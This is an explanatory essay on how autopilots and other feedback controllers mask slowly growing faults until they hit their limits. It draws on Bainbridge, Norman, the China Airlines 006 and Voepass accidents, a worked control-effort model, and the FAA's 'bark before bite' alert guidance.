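# Automation that hides trouble until too late, and whether self-monitoring systems solve the problem

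## The complaint that automation hides trouble and reports it too late

An automatic control system holds something at a chosen setting without a person's help, such as a room at 20 degrees, a car at a steady speed or an airliner at 35,000 feet. It corrects for whatever pushes the thing off its setting, whether that is cold, wind or a fault. Since 1960, mathematicians, psychologists and people who study accidents have complained that while the correction works, everything looks normal and nobody learns that something is wrong. When it stops working, the people in charge suddenly have to deal with the problem, with little time to understand it. Many engineers have answered with self-monitoring systems, which are automatic systems that also check their own performance, condition or limits and can report on them. Whether such systems solve the problem depends on the exact complaint, and the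 critics did not all mean the same thing.

### Loops, autopilots and supervisors

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, describes a feedback loop as a repeated cycle of sensing, computation and actuation. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. A cruise control does the same with speed and throttle. The gap between setting and measurement is the error. The control effort is how much the controller is doing to keep the error small, such as how far it has opened the throttle.

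Engineers value feedback because it keeps a system on target even when the system itself changes, but this is also how it can hide trouble. The PID controller, one of the most common controllers, adds three terms, which are proportional to the present error, the error accumulated over time, and the rate at which the error is changing. As FBSwiki explains, the accumulated term brings the error to zero once the system settles. If a brake starts to drag on a car under cruise control, the speed dips, the throttle opens, and the speed recovers. The fault then shows up in the throttle position, which the driver doesn't watch, rather than on the speedometer. If the fault pushes with strength d, the error settles at zero as long as d is no greater than the authority limit U, the largest correction the controller is able or allowed to make. The car stays below its set speed only when d exceeds U.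 Silent compensation means correcting for a fault without telling anyone, so that the output still looks normal.

An autopilot is a set of such loops that flies an aircraft. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper on the human problems of automated cockpits, Wiener and Curry (1980) describe flight control as a set of nested loops. In the innermost loop, a yaw damper suppresses a side-to-side oscillation that is usually too quick for a pilot to control. The next loop is moment-to-moment steering, which a pilot can do by hand or leave to the autopilot, and the one after that is navigation. The outermost loop contains occasional decisions such as diverting to another airport. As machines take over the inner loops, the pilot becomes a supervising operator, who watches the automatic equipment and takes over when it fails or meets a situation it cannot manage. People in the field describe such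 an operator as "out of the loop". The handover is the return of control to that operator.

### Too fast to criticise, too smooth to notice

The worry dates back at least to the 1940s, when Alan Turing was planning one of the first electronic computers. He wrote to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby that a machine that only follows instructions would have the "disagreeable feature" of being "entirely uncritical when anything goes wrong". The Wolfram Institute's *Human Language and Machine Language* quotes the letter. Turing credited the point to Ashby and added that people didn't always have to use the machine that way.

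Norbert Wiener (1960), the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, conceded in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But he argued that nothing guarantees they will understand it in less time than the machine takes to do its work, so their criticism may have no effect "until long after it is relevant". He compared the case to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

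An off switch is not enough if the person using it lacks the information to decide when to stop the machine. Wiener compared this person to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand because the patient receives no signals about the body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The harm comes from the delay between what the machine does and when the owner learns of it, so it can happen even if the factory is slow by human standards.

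Wiener had no accidents to cite and reasoned from fables and from game-playing programs, which could already beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. By 1980 there had been many accidents, and Earl Wiener (a different man) and Curry collected a number of them. They observed that autopilots had a disconcerting way of failing "gracefully", so gently that the crew might not notice until the aircraft was far out of limits. A Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic lost 30,000 feet after its autopilot disengaged this way. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and they flew into the ground in a slow descending spiral. The voice recorder showed that an altitude chime had sounded in the cockpit.

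In those two cases the automatic control had stopped working. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works and power stations, described how control that is still working can also hide trouble. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) says that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes that would have revealed it, so the trend shows only when it is already beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that the automatic equipment should also watch for unusual movement in the variables it controls. She also objected to engineers' praise for "graceful degradation", the ability to get worse gradually instead of breaking down, which they counted as an advantage of people over machines. She argued that designers should not copy it, because gradual decline in a machine is hard to detect,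 and that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Most of Bainbridge's short paper explains why the supervising operator cannot be relied on to catch the decline. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And the company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, so the operator cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them.

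Taking over is no easier. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in at once lacks that feel, and their manual skills have decayed from lack of use. They may set the process swinging back and forth and then be unable to tell a fault in the plant from the effects of their own clumsy corrections. Bainbridge concluded that the right response depends on the speed of the failure. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

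### The missing commentary

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought both sides of this debate had overlooked the ordinary fact that people who work together talk. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, a paper for a Royal Society meeting that was published in 1990, Norman (1989) built his case around an incident that an airline captain had reported to NASA's voluntary safety reporting system in 1987.

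The aircraft had three engines and a crew of three. Shortly after it levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer, who looked after the fuel, told the captain that the gauge for tank number 3 was dropping, even though he was feeding all three engines from tank number 2. The captain sent him back to the cabin to look at the wing through a window. While he was away, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right, and told the first officer, who was flying, to disengage the autopilot and check. The aircraft began to roll. The second officer came back and reported that a lot of fuel was streaming off the wing. By then one side was about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other, and the autopilot had been keeping the wings level by gradually turning the wheel further as the imbalance grew.

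The information was in view, because an autopilot of that kind moves the same wheel that the pilots use. But none of the three people in the cockpit saw it move until the remark about the fuel made them look. Norman later took part in an informal replay in NASA's Boeing 727 simulator, in which the second officer again missed the wheel's position, although he had read the incident report. One informal run proves little, but it does suggest that a cue can be in full view and still be useless as a warning.

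According to Norman, it would have helped if the autopilot had signalled that it was compensating more than usual, or at least more than when the crew first engaged it. Such a signal expresses a reflective judgement, which is a system's judgement about how its own work is going. An example is "I am having to correct more and more." This describes the correcting rather than the aircraft, as "Tank 3 is falling" would, so a system could report it without any information about a leak.

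In one thought experiment, a captain hands control to the autopilot. In another, the captain hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. The two arrangements are alike to the captain, since someone or something else is flying in both. Then fuel starts to leak from one wing, or an outer engine slowly loses power. An engine did lose power this way in 1985 on a China Airlines 747, and the autopilot compensated until it no longer could. If the autopilot is flying, the crew will find out only by chance. Norman expected that the first officer would before long say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more" and wonder aloud why, so the crew would almost certainly catch either problem much earlier.

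This is thin evidence. Norman planned a formal experiment on the two situations but had none to report. His best support is the fuel leak itself, where an unexplained remark by the second officer, who had no idea what the gauge meant, prompted the captain to look around. He also drew on Edwin Hutchins's studies of navigation teams, in which constant talk kept everyone informed, trained newcomers and caught errors. The thought experiments are still persuasive because the first officer only has to make a short remark, without diagnosing anything, while the wheel is still far from its stop.

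### The argument in premises

With these versions side by side, the complaint comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The machine compensates for a growing fault without telling anyone.
2. It gives a signal only when some measured value crosses a threshold, or when it reaches its limit and disengages.
3. People who have not been following the process need time to find out what is happening before they can act well.
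4. The time left after the signal is shorter than the time they need.

Therefore they act too late, or act wrongly, and the harm occurs.

The last two premises reduce to a comparison of two times. The lead time, L, is the time between the warning and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. H is the time people need to understand and respond. The complaint holds wherever L is shorter than H, and a designer can address it by lengthening L, shortening H, or making the outcome independent of H.

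The premises are not equally well supported. Compensation follows from the mathematics of feedback, but designers choose to make it silent, and they could have connected the control effort to a display or an alarm. The second premise describes the equipment of the time and is the easiest to change. The third has the most research behind it. Whether the fourth holds depends heavily on the setting, and it was false in the fuel-leak incident, because the second officer spoke up while there was still time. Twenty-five years after his first paper, Norman (2014) gave rough figures for flying and driving in *The Human Side of Automation*. The pilots of an airliner in trouble at cruising height may have several minutes before it would hit the ground, and they train for emergencies in simulators. A car driver has one or two seconds, in a car that covers about 90 feet each second at 60 miles per hour,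 and has usually had no such training. Norman therefore wanted a car's automation to tell the driver when it was nearing its limits.

### Three charges that need different remedies

Critics of automation tend to treat three complaints as one. They say that it hides trouble, reports trouble late, and cannot handle conditions its designers did not foresee. A machine can have any one of these faults without the others.

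The fuel leak is almost purely a case of automation hiding trouble. The autopilot never reached its limit and the crew had time to act, but they did not know there was a problem. The remedy is to show the crew the control effort or its trend, which does not require the machine to understand the cause. An autopilot can record that the wheel has turned ten degrees in the past hour without any model of fuel.

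Reporting trouble too late is a separate fault from hiding it. In Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, no controller was masking anything, but the owner learned that the bottles would not sell only after the money was gone. The remedy is an earlier signal, which usually means a lower threshold and therefore more false alarms. Showing the control effort will not fix lateness when a fault goes from first sign to disaster in a few seconds, because nobody can read a trend that short.

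Helplessness is the hardest of the charges to answer, since a machine may report its difficulty openly and early and still have no way to resolve it. Turing's "uncritical" computer is an early description of this helplessness. Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 of literal-minded machines, and *When AI Agents Misbehave* (Woods, 2025) applies that warning to present-day software agents. The danger is a system that cannot check whether its model of the world matches the situation it is in. When the two differ, the system takes actions that suit the model but not the situation, and it detects no problem to report. The remedies are wider competence or a fallback, which is a simpler and safer action that the machine takes by itself when it can no longer do its task. Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown as the fallback for any plant that is cheap and simple to shut down.

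Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place. An autopilot that clearly displayed how hard it was working would have shown the crew the fuel leak, but it would not have checked for leaks itself. A car that brakes to a stop whenever it cannot handle a situation may not need a supervisor with quick reactions, but it may still not show its passengers why it stopped.

### Silence without automation

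Norman put the word "problem" in quotation marks in his title because he did not think automation was to blame. His counterexample, which involved no automation, was the crash of an Air New England Twin Otter on the night of 17 June 1979. The aircraft was approaching Hyannis on Cape Cod in fog with two pilots and eight passengers, and the captain was flying. The first officer testified that he called out the aircraft's height as it descended, at 500, 200 and 100 feet above the minimum for the approach, at the minimum, and at 100 feet below it. The captain answered none of the callouts. The aircraft flew into woods 1.5 nautical miles short of the runway, and the captain died, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

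The first officer saw nothing unusual in the silence, because this captain hardly ever answered. The captain also often flew low, and he was president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. Norman wrote that the captain was incapacitated, "possibly even dead from a heart attack". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, could not establish conclusively why the crew failed to react. It believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired his performance, and it also blamed poor coordination between the two pilots.

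The first officer was not unusually slow. The Board cited a simulator study at United Airlines in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it. H in the four premises can therefore be large even for a trained pilot who sits next to the trouble with a full set of instruments.

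The case supports Norman's argument that the fault lies in the lack of feedback, since a silent human at the controls can do the same damage as a silent machine. But it also weakens his thought experiment, because the first officer who wonders aloud about the wheel is an idealised colleague, unlike the captain at Hyannis. Human crews provide a running commentary only when rank, habit and training allow it. Norman accepted this, and thought that two pilots who treated each other as equals and followed the callout procedures would have discovered the incapacitation. A designer should therefore copy a good crew, which is a more demanding model than just any human.

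Norman argued that the machine equivalent would be easy to build for a known case but hard to build in general, and people who cite him for the complaint often leave out the second part. Any competent programmer, he wrote, could make a system that watches for growing rudder or wheel compensation, or for a tank that loses fuel when it should not. But the next incident will involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. To notice in general that a tank's level is falling when the fuel should be coming from another tank, a machine would need a representation of the aircraft's systems and a way to reason about what each control setting implies. It would also need to monitor its own monitoring. Artificial intelligence laboratories were working on such things in 1989, but nobody knew how to do it for the general case.

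No one knew how to deliver the message either. The existing method gave each instrument a single threshold and a buzzer, and these alarms were so numerous and unreliable that they had become a nuisance. Systems that reported more risked acting like a back-seat driver, in Norman's comparison. Besides insensitivity, his explanation for why designers had left the feedback out was that the automation does not need it. For example, an engineer assigned to build a device that holds the wings level has finished the task once the device does that.

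Norman concluded, against the usual view, that the trouble with automation was that it was "not powerful enough". Wiener and Curry had suggested that cockpit automation might already have gone past the best amount. Norman thought it had reached an intermediate level, where it could take over routine work from people but could not handle every abnormality or communicate what it was doing, and that designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. Wiener and Curry had made a related guess about reliability: equipment that often fails keeps its operators alert and practised, very reliable equipment seldom needs them, and equipment in between may be the most insidious. If Norman is right, some of the remedy is further automation, namely a monitor, the part of a system that watches for trouble. This raises Bainbridge's earlier question of who notices when the alarm system itself is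 not working, which led her to mention "alarms on alarms".

### What was still unresolved in 2017

Barry Strauch, who had worked on the China Airlines case and others for the National Transportation Safety Board, revisited the complaint in 2017. His *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute to Bainbridge that reuses her title, found that the main difficulties she described remained. People still monitored poorly over long periods, took over badly when something had already gone wrong, struggled to find the cause of several simultaneous alarms, and received too little training in the systems they supervised. Operators can also misread a warning that is prompt and visible. When an oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010, alarms went off in the control room almost immediately, but for more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to a harmless gap in the flow. They restarted the pumps twice, which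 pushed more oil out through the break.

Strauch doubted that anyone would resolve these problems soon, if ever. Designers cannot promise a system free of anomalies, so regulators and the public will insist on a human standby, who will have the weaknesses that Bainbridge described. Barshi later wrote in the air-safety magazine *HindSight* that aviation still struggles to bring the supervisor back into control in time. Yet the accident record has improved. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States in 1983, but by 2017 the country had gone four years without a fatal commercial jet crash. Strauch attributed the improvement partly to better hardware, procedures and training, and partly to systems that warn pilots of terrain, weather and other aircraft early enough to avoid them. Those systems detect specific, well-understood dangers, and Norman had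 called monitors of that kind easy to build.

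## How an autopilot hides a growing fault, and the rule that it must warn before its limit

In Norman's fuel-leak incident, the control wheel turned further and further while the wings stayed level. A two-equation model behaves the same way and can be used to calculate how much warning a designer loses by attaching the alarm to the wrong quantity.

### A controller with a growing fault

Let x be the error, such as the angle by which an aircraft has tipped away from wings level. The controller pushes on it with strength u and the fault pushes with strength d, so the error changes at the rate

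x' = u + d

The controller uses two of the three PID terms, those for the present error and the accumulated error:

u = −(kp·x + ki·∫x dt), where u must stay between −100 and +100

The constants kp and ki set how strongly the autopilot responds to the current error and to the error accumulated over time. The control effort is the size of u, and the authority limit is 100. The fault d grows steadily from zero, like a leak that lightens one wing, and equals 0.5t after t seconds. With kp = 2 and ki = 1, the error settles to a steady value without oscillating.

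To offset the fault, the control effort has to grow by 0.5 every second. Once the error has settled, the present-error term is constant, so all the growth has to come from the accumulated term, which grows at the rate ki·x. The error therefore settles at x = 0.5 within about six seconds and stays there until the control effort reaches its limit of 100, at 200 seconds. After that, the fault keeps growing but the control effort can't, and the error is 0.5 + 0.25(t − 200)².

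| Time (s) | Fault | Control effort | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 75 | 75 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 204 | 102 | 100 | 4.5 |
| 210 | 105 | 100 | 25.5 |
| 220 | 110 | 100 | 100.5 |

An alarm that sounds when the error reaches 5 goes off about 4 seconds after the controller has hit its limit, while one set at half the available control effort goes off 100 seconds before it.

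Making the error alarm more sensitive doesn't solve the problem. With a threshold of 1, it still sounds more than a second late. With a threshold of 0.4, it sounds three seconds into the fault and stays on, so the alarm is the same for a trivial fault as for one about to overwhelm the controller. This is because the settled error depends on the fault's rate of growth, while the control effort depends on its size.

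The loop therefore hides slow faults best. If the fault grew at 10 per second instead of 0.5, the error alarm set at 5 would sound in under two seconds, before the effort alarm sounded at five seconds and the controller reached its limit at ten. If a fault of strength 150 appeared all at once, the controller could never fully offset it, and no setting of the effort alarm would give useful warning.

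In the table, the controller keeps pushing as hard as it can after it reaches its limit, so the shortfall is small at first. If it instead switched itself off at 200 seconds, nothing would oppose the fault, and the error would pass 5 in less than a twentieth of a second. Whoever took over would immediately have to supply a correction that the controller had built up over more than three minutes.

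In real aircraft, turbulence and ordinary turns also move the wheel, so an effort alarm can go off when nothing is wrong. But a flight recorder has recorded a case that follows the model closely.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), light turbulence made the speed fluctuate, and the automatic throttle reduced power on all four engines. When it increased power again, three engines responded, but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low power and flamed out about a minute and a half later.

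With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right, and the autopilot turned the control wheel left to hold the wings level. It controlled roll only with the ailerons and spoilers, movable surfaces on the wings, and could not use the rudder. It could apply at most the equivalent of about 22.9° of wheel.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
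| 10:11:05 | centred | level | all engines at reduced power |
| 10:12:40 | about 7° left | about 2° left | No. 4 engine about to flame out |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | 3° left | No. 4 engine out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | about 3° left | autopilot at its limit |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level | slow roll to the right under way |
| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right | captain trying to lower the nose through the autopilot |
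| 10:14:50 | about 20° left | 64° right | captain disconnects the autopilot |

Until the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft kept its height and stayed within about 3.5° of level. Its heading drifted by only about 4° in nearly three minutes. Meanwhile the wheel went from centred to as far as the autopilot could turn it.

An alert at half authority would have sounded when the wheel reached about 11.5°. The wheel moved from 7° to 20° in the 30 seconds after 10:12:40. If it moved at a constant rate, it passed 11.5° at about 10:12:50, two minutes before the captain disconnected the autopilot. Even if the rate varied, the wheel must have passed 11.5° within those 30 seconds, so the alert would have preceded the disconnection by 100 to 130 seconds.

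An alert at 35° of bank would have come much later. The bank grew from 23° to 64° in the 17 seconds after 10:14:33. At a constant rate, it would have reached 35° at about 10:14:38, 12 seconds before the disconnection. The roll was speeding up, so the aircraft reached 35° a little later, and the alert would have given less than 12 seconds of warning.

Both estimates count back from the disconnection, because the NTSB judged that by then only immediate and correct action could have led to a safe recovery. The exact moment when recovery became impossible is unknown, but a difference of a few seconds could make the second alert useless while hardly affecting the first.

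Disconnecting the autopilot also released its correction, as in the model. The control wheel returned to centre within three or four seconds. By 10:15:00 it had gone 59° to the right, in the direction of the roll, and seven seconds later it was 57° to the left. The aircraft rolled through a full circle and dived into cloud. The crew could no longer tell which way was up and believed that their attitude instruments had failed. The captain regained control after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. Forces during the descent had torn off large parts of the horizontal tail, and two people were seriously injured.

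### What the autopilot hid from the crew

Norman, who used this accident as a case study, wrote that the crew was unaware of the developing problem and had too little time to find the cause and act once the autopilot had reached its limit.

The investigation does not support much of that account. The flight engineer saw that the fourth engine had not responded, moved its throttle by hand and told the captain. When the engine flamed out, he reported that to the captain, and the first officer asked air traffic control for a lower altitude. The NTSB found that the captain was "totally cognizant" of the engine situation and that the crew had more than enough time to prevent the upset, since 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between the first uneven thrust and the autopilot's disconnection. The same engine had lost power on two flights earlier that week, and each time the crew had restarted it at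 a lower altitude and flown on.

The crew did not know how close the aircraft was to going out of control. The Board's findings support Norman on this point. It concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the wheel would have shown the crew that the situation was getting worse. The captain did not include the wheel in his regular instrument scan, and his hands were not on it.

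Norman's imagined first officer wonders aloud why he has to correct so much, but the China Airlines crew already knew why their autopilot was correcting. A useful report would have told them how much correction the autopilot had left, which requires no diagnosis of the cause.

The crew could also have acted on a warning. The autopilot was near its limit, but the aircraft was not, because nobody had touched the rudder. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots who lost an engine with the autopilot on to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred. It also stated that the rudder trim was strong enough to compensate for a failed outer engine with the other three at maximum continuous thrust. An alert at 10:12:50 would have given the captain two minutes to carry out a procedure he had been taught.

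It is less certain that the captain would have responded. His attention was on the airspeed, which fell from 251 to 225 knots in the two minutes before 10:14:33. He did not notice the bank grow past 45° on the attitude indicator, right next to the airspeed indicator, so he might well have missed another light or dial too. A sound would have been more likely to get his attention, though he was already dealing with an engine failure and a loss of speed.

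The Board argued that if the captain had disconnected the autopilot when the engine first failed to respond, he would have had to make the corrections himself and would probably have noticed that they were growing. It named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a review for the US transport department, lists the accident as over-reliance after a fatiguing flight. But the Board had considered whether the captain was fatigued, ten hours into a night flight, and decided that his actions did not support that explanation. It made no recommendations, so it did not call for any change to the autopilot.

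### A roll too slow to feel

The Board did ask for a change six years later, after a different kind of failure. Early on 12 December 1991, an Evergreen International 747 was carrying cargo from New York to Anchorage, at 31,000 feet in darkness with the autopilot on. Warning lights for the navigation system came on near Thunder Bay, Ontario. When the crew checked their other instruments, they found the aircraft had rolled more than 90° to the right. It lost about 10,000 feet and nearly reached the speed of sound before the crew regained control, and a section of the wing's skin came off. They landed at Duluth without injuries.

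The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1992) describes two earlier upsets of the same type. In 1989 a British Airways 747 rolled slowly to about 52° before the crew disengaged the autopilot, and in 1990 an Air Canada 747 reached about 71°. Investigators traced both to a failed roll computer in the autopilot. The roll computer was also the most likely cause on the Evergreen aircraft. The manufacturer had already received that unit for repair three times, twice because it had commanded rolls the crew had not requested.

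In these three cases the autopilot itself caused the roll, rather than compensating for a fault elsewhere. An alarm on its control effort might not have sounded, because a small command held for long enough can bank an aircraft steeply. A bank-angle alert suits this fault much better than the China Airlines one. Here the roll was so slow that an alert at 35° would have come well before the aircraft reached 95°.

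The Board also found a flaw in how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, tested autopilots. Its 1968 guidance treated three seconds as a reasonable delay in cruise between the aircraft's response to a malfunction and the pilot's correction. That works if the malfunction produces a jolt that the pilot recognises, but a roll that the crew can barely perceive can go on for far longer. The Board asked the FAA to require audible and visual bank warnings in 747s, and to add slow autopilot failures to its guidance.

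### The FAA proposes a warning

In 1994 the FAA set up a team to study how crews and cockpit automation worked together, and in 1999 it published a draft general policy, ANM-99-01, for comment. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness During Autopilot Operation* (1999) explains that the agency had always approved autopilots as conveniences that reduced the crew's workload and left them fully responsible for the flight path. It had assumed that crews would notice trouble through their training and procedures, a dedicated failure warning, or simply a change in the aircraft's attitude or engine sound. Recent accidents had convinced the FAA that such natural cues were not enough by themselves.

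Besides the Evergreen roll, its main example was ice, which builds up gradually on the wings and tail and changes how an aircraft responds to its controls. A pilot flying by hand may feel the difference, but nobody does when the autopilot is on. The autopilot can then reach the limit of its control authority and disconnect. The pilots suddenly have to fly an aircraft that is close to stalling, performs badly because of the ice, and is out of trim, meaning it will not fly straight unless someone holds the controls away from neutral.

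Under the proposal, the crew would get a sound and a visual caution before this happened. The FAA listed the conditions that manufacturers should consider for the alert:

- the autopilot is at the limit of its control authority
- the aircraft is out of trim, or the autopilot is adjusting the trim unusually fast
- the speed is above the range intended for the autopilot, or below about 1.2 times the stalling speed
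- the bank or pitch angle is beyond what the autopilot is meant to use

China Airlines 006 shows roughly how much the choice among these alerts matters. The autopilot was at its authority limit for 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it. An authority-limit alert delayed by ten seconds to ignore brief gusts would still have given the crew 57 seconds. A bank alert set at 35° would have given them 12 at most. The low-speed alert would not have sounded, because the NTSB put the stalling speed at about 155 knots, which would have set the alert threshold at about 186, and the aircraft was still flying at 221 when the crew lost control.

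### Objections, and the exemption for sudden faults

Five commenters replied. The FAA's final policy of February 2001, *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, includes their objections and the agency's answers.

One commenter argued that autopilots in service had proved safe and that the alert would change the crew's job. Pilots are supposed to monitor the autopilot all the time, and they might do so less if they could count on a warning. The FAA answered that it intended the alert as an extra safeguard for a vigilant crew, and compared it with existing warnings of rising ground or a failed engine. It also cited several serious incidents and accidents over ten years in which an autopilot had disconnected with the aircraft out of trim or at an unusual attitude. Those cases are good evidence that crews miss things without an alert, but they don't show whether crews watch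 less carefully once they have one. The FAA answered that concern only by stating its intention and comparing the alert with existing warnings.

Several commenters expected nuisance alerts, since some of the listed conditions occur in normal flight. The FAA agreed that a badly designed alert could lead the crew to act unnecessarily. But it left the list essentially unchanged, and it didn't specify how close to its authority limit an autopilot should get, or for how long, before the alert sounds. Each manufacturer has to choose a threshold so that the alert sounds early enough to help but rarely sounds needlessly.

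The objection that changed the policy most was about faults in the autopilot itself. Under the draft, the alert would come before conditions led to an automatic disconnection, early enough for the pilots to get their hands on the controls. Commenters pointed out that an autopilot with a detected failure would then have to stay on, steering the aircraft wrongly, while the crew got ready. For most failures it is safer to disconnect at once.

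The FAA accepted this, and its final policy requires no alert before the autopilot disconnects because of a fault inside its processor or a failed servo, the motor that moves the controls. The crew still get a sound and a visual warning when it disconnects. The earlier alert is for conditions that last or build up over time. The FAA's example is an autopilot that has been close to its maximum roll authority for a specific period.

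The exemption follows from the same arithmetic as the model, in which a sudden fault leaves no time to warn anyone. The policy therefore does not help a crew who must take over without notice after a sudden failure. The policy also applies only to failures that the autopilot detects. The Evergreen autopilot stayed on throughout the slow roll, so a crew in that position would depend on the bank-angle alert.

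Commenters also disagreed about how far a warning could substitute for a better autopilot. Under the draft, pilots should be able to disconnect the autopilot at any time without meeting unacceptable forces on the controls. Some commenters objected that this gave manufacturers no credit for warning the crew about bad trim, and would require a trim function that most autopilots did not support. The final wording allows a significant jolt in abnormal conditions, as long as pilots can handle it without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

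### "Bark before bite"

The policy was non-binding interim guidance for approving new autopilots, and it did not by itself add an alert to any aircraft already flying. The FAA planned to move its contents into the advisory circular on autopilots, which describes one acceptable way to comply with the regulations. In the current version, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the alert is in paragraph 45.d under the nickname "bark before bite". The US Department of Transportation's *Alert Functional Elements* (2013) quotes the same instruction from the previous version, so the core of it predates 2014. The FAA's web page for the circular, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), lists it as active.

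Paragraph 45.d begins by describing autopilots that had been working normally, at up to the limit of their authority, for an extended period while the crew did not know of the danger. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider an alert in three situations. The first is a sustained roll command, which may mean that the autopilot is compensating for uneven ice, unbalanced fuel or unequal thrust. The second is a sustained pitch command, for example because the automatic trim has stopped working. The third is a bank or pitch angle beyond the autopilot's normal limits.

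Unbalanced fuel and unequal thrust are the troubles in Norman's two autopilot cases. The alert is also close to what he asked for, because it depends on how hard the autopilot is correcting and does not require it to find the cause. But the alert is coarser than his first officer's running commentary, because the autopilot can stay silent until its effort reaches a threshold chosen by the manufacturer. The crew of the leaking aircraft might have heard nothing until the imbalance was large.

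The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay on when the aircraft is out of trim. If it has to disconnect for that reason, the alert should come early enough for the crew to recognise the condition and disconnect it themselves. The FAA also notes in its circular that an autopilot may be a significant help in bad conditions, so a manufacturer need not make it switch off whenever its performance suffers. But the design should address the possibility that the autopilot will "mask a condition from the flightcrew". For instance, the crew should get an alert once ice begins to affect the autopilot's performance.

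The regulation behind the circular is stricter about airspeed. It requires some means of keeping the aircraft within an acceptable margin of its normal speed range while the autopilot is on. The FAA requires this because pilots cannot be relied on to notice a change of speed from the airspeed display alone, and because some autopilots stay engaged until the aircraft slows to a stall. The manufacturer may design the autopilot to correct the speed, or to alert the crew and then either disconnect or stay engaged.

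A flight in the Republic of Congo on 29 July 2023 shows why speed needs separate attention. *In Service Feedback* (2026), published by the aircraft's maker, ATR, describes an ATR 72 that lost an engine about 1,000 feet below its cruising level. The autopilot was set to hold a chosen rate of climb. With half the power gone, the aircraft could keep climbing at that rate only by losing speed, and it slowed until it went out of control. The crew recovered it. The effect of the fault appeared in the airspeed, much as it appeared in the control wheel on the China Airlines flight, where the autopilot was holding the wings level.

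### An alert that came in time and did not help

An early warning helps only if the crew act on it, and the crash of Voepass flight 2283 in Brazil on 9 August 2024 shows that they do not always do so. The aircraft, also an ATR 72, had a monitor that warned pilots when ice was reducing its performance. Unlike the control-effort alert in paragraph 45.d, this monitor measures how the aircraft is flying rather than how hard the autopilot is working, but both are meant to tell the crew about a gradual decline before they lose control.

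The monitor issued messages graded by severity. Air Data News' *Preliminary report indicates intense icing and sudden loss of control* explains that "cruise speed low" meant the aircraft was flying about 10% below its expected speed, and "degraded performance" meant extra drag had cut performance by 22% to 28%. The final report by CENIPA, Brazil's air accident investigator, found that the aircraft took off with its airframe de-icing system not working and then met severe icing. The "cruise speed low" warning sounded eight times during the flight, but the pilots did not carry out the required procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Brazil report cites icing, pilot actions, safety culture in deadly Voepass crash*.

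The "degraded performance" alert came with a single chime less than two minutes before the loss of control, while the crew were talking to air traffic control. The crew had switched off the airframe de-icing 21 seconds before the alert. According to the timeline in AeroInside's *Voepass AT72 at Sao Paulo on Aug 9th 2024*, the captain continued his approach briefing five seconds after the alert. About half a minute after it, the first officer remarked on "a lot of ice". FlightGlobal reported that the stall alert and a warning to increase speed came on only after the speed had fallen from 184 to 169 knots as the aircraft turned. The aircraft rolled 52° left and then 94° right and fell in a flat spin. All 62 people on board died.

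That last alert before the stall gave the Voepass crew somewhat less than the two minutes that a half-authority alert would have given the China Airlines captain, but milder warnings had come earlier. The crew could have used that time to leave the icing. Jovem Pan's *Cenipa divulga relatório sobre acidente da Voepass* reports that, according to the lead investigator, the aircraft was not approved for severe icing but could have flown out of it. The aircraft therefore crashed even though the crew had been warned and a remedy was available.

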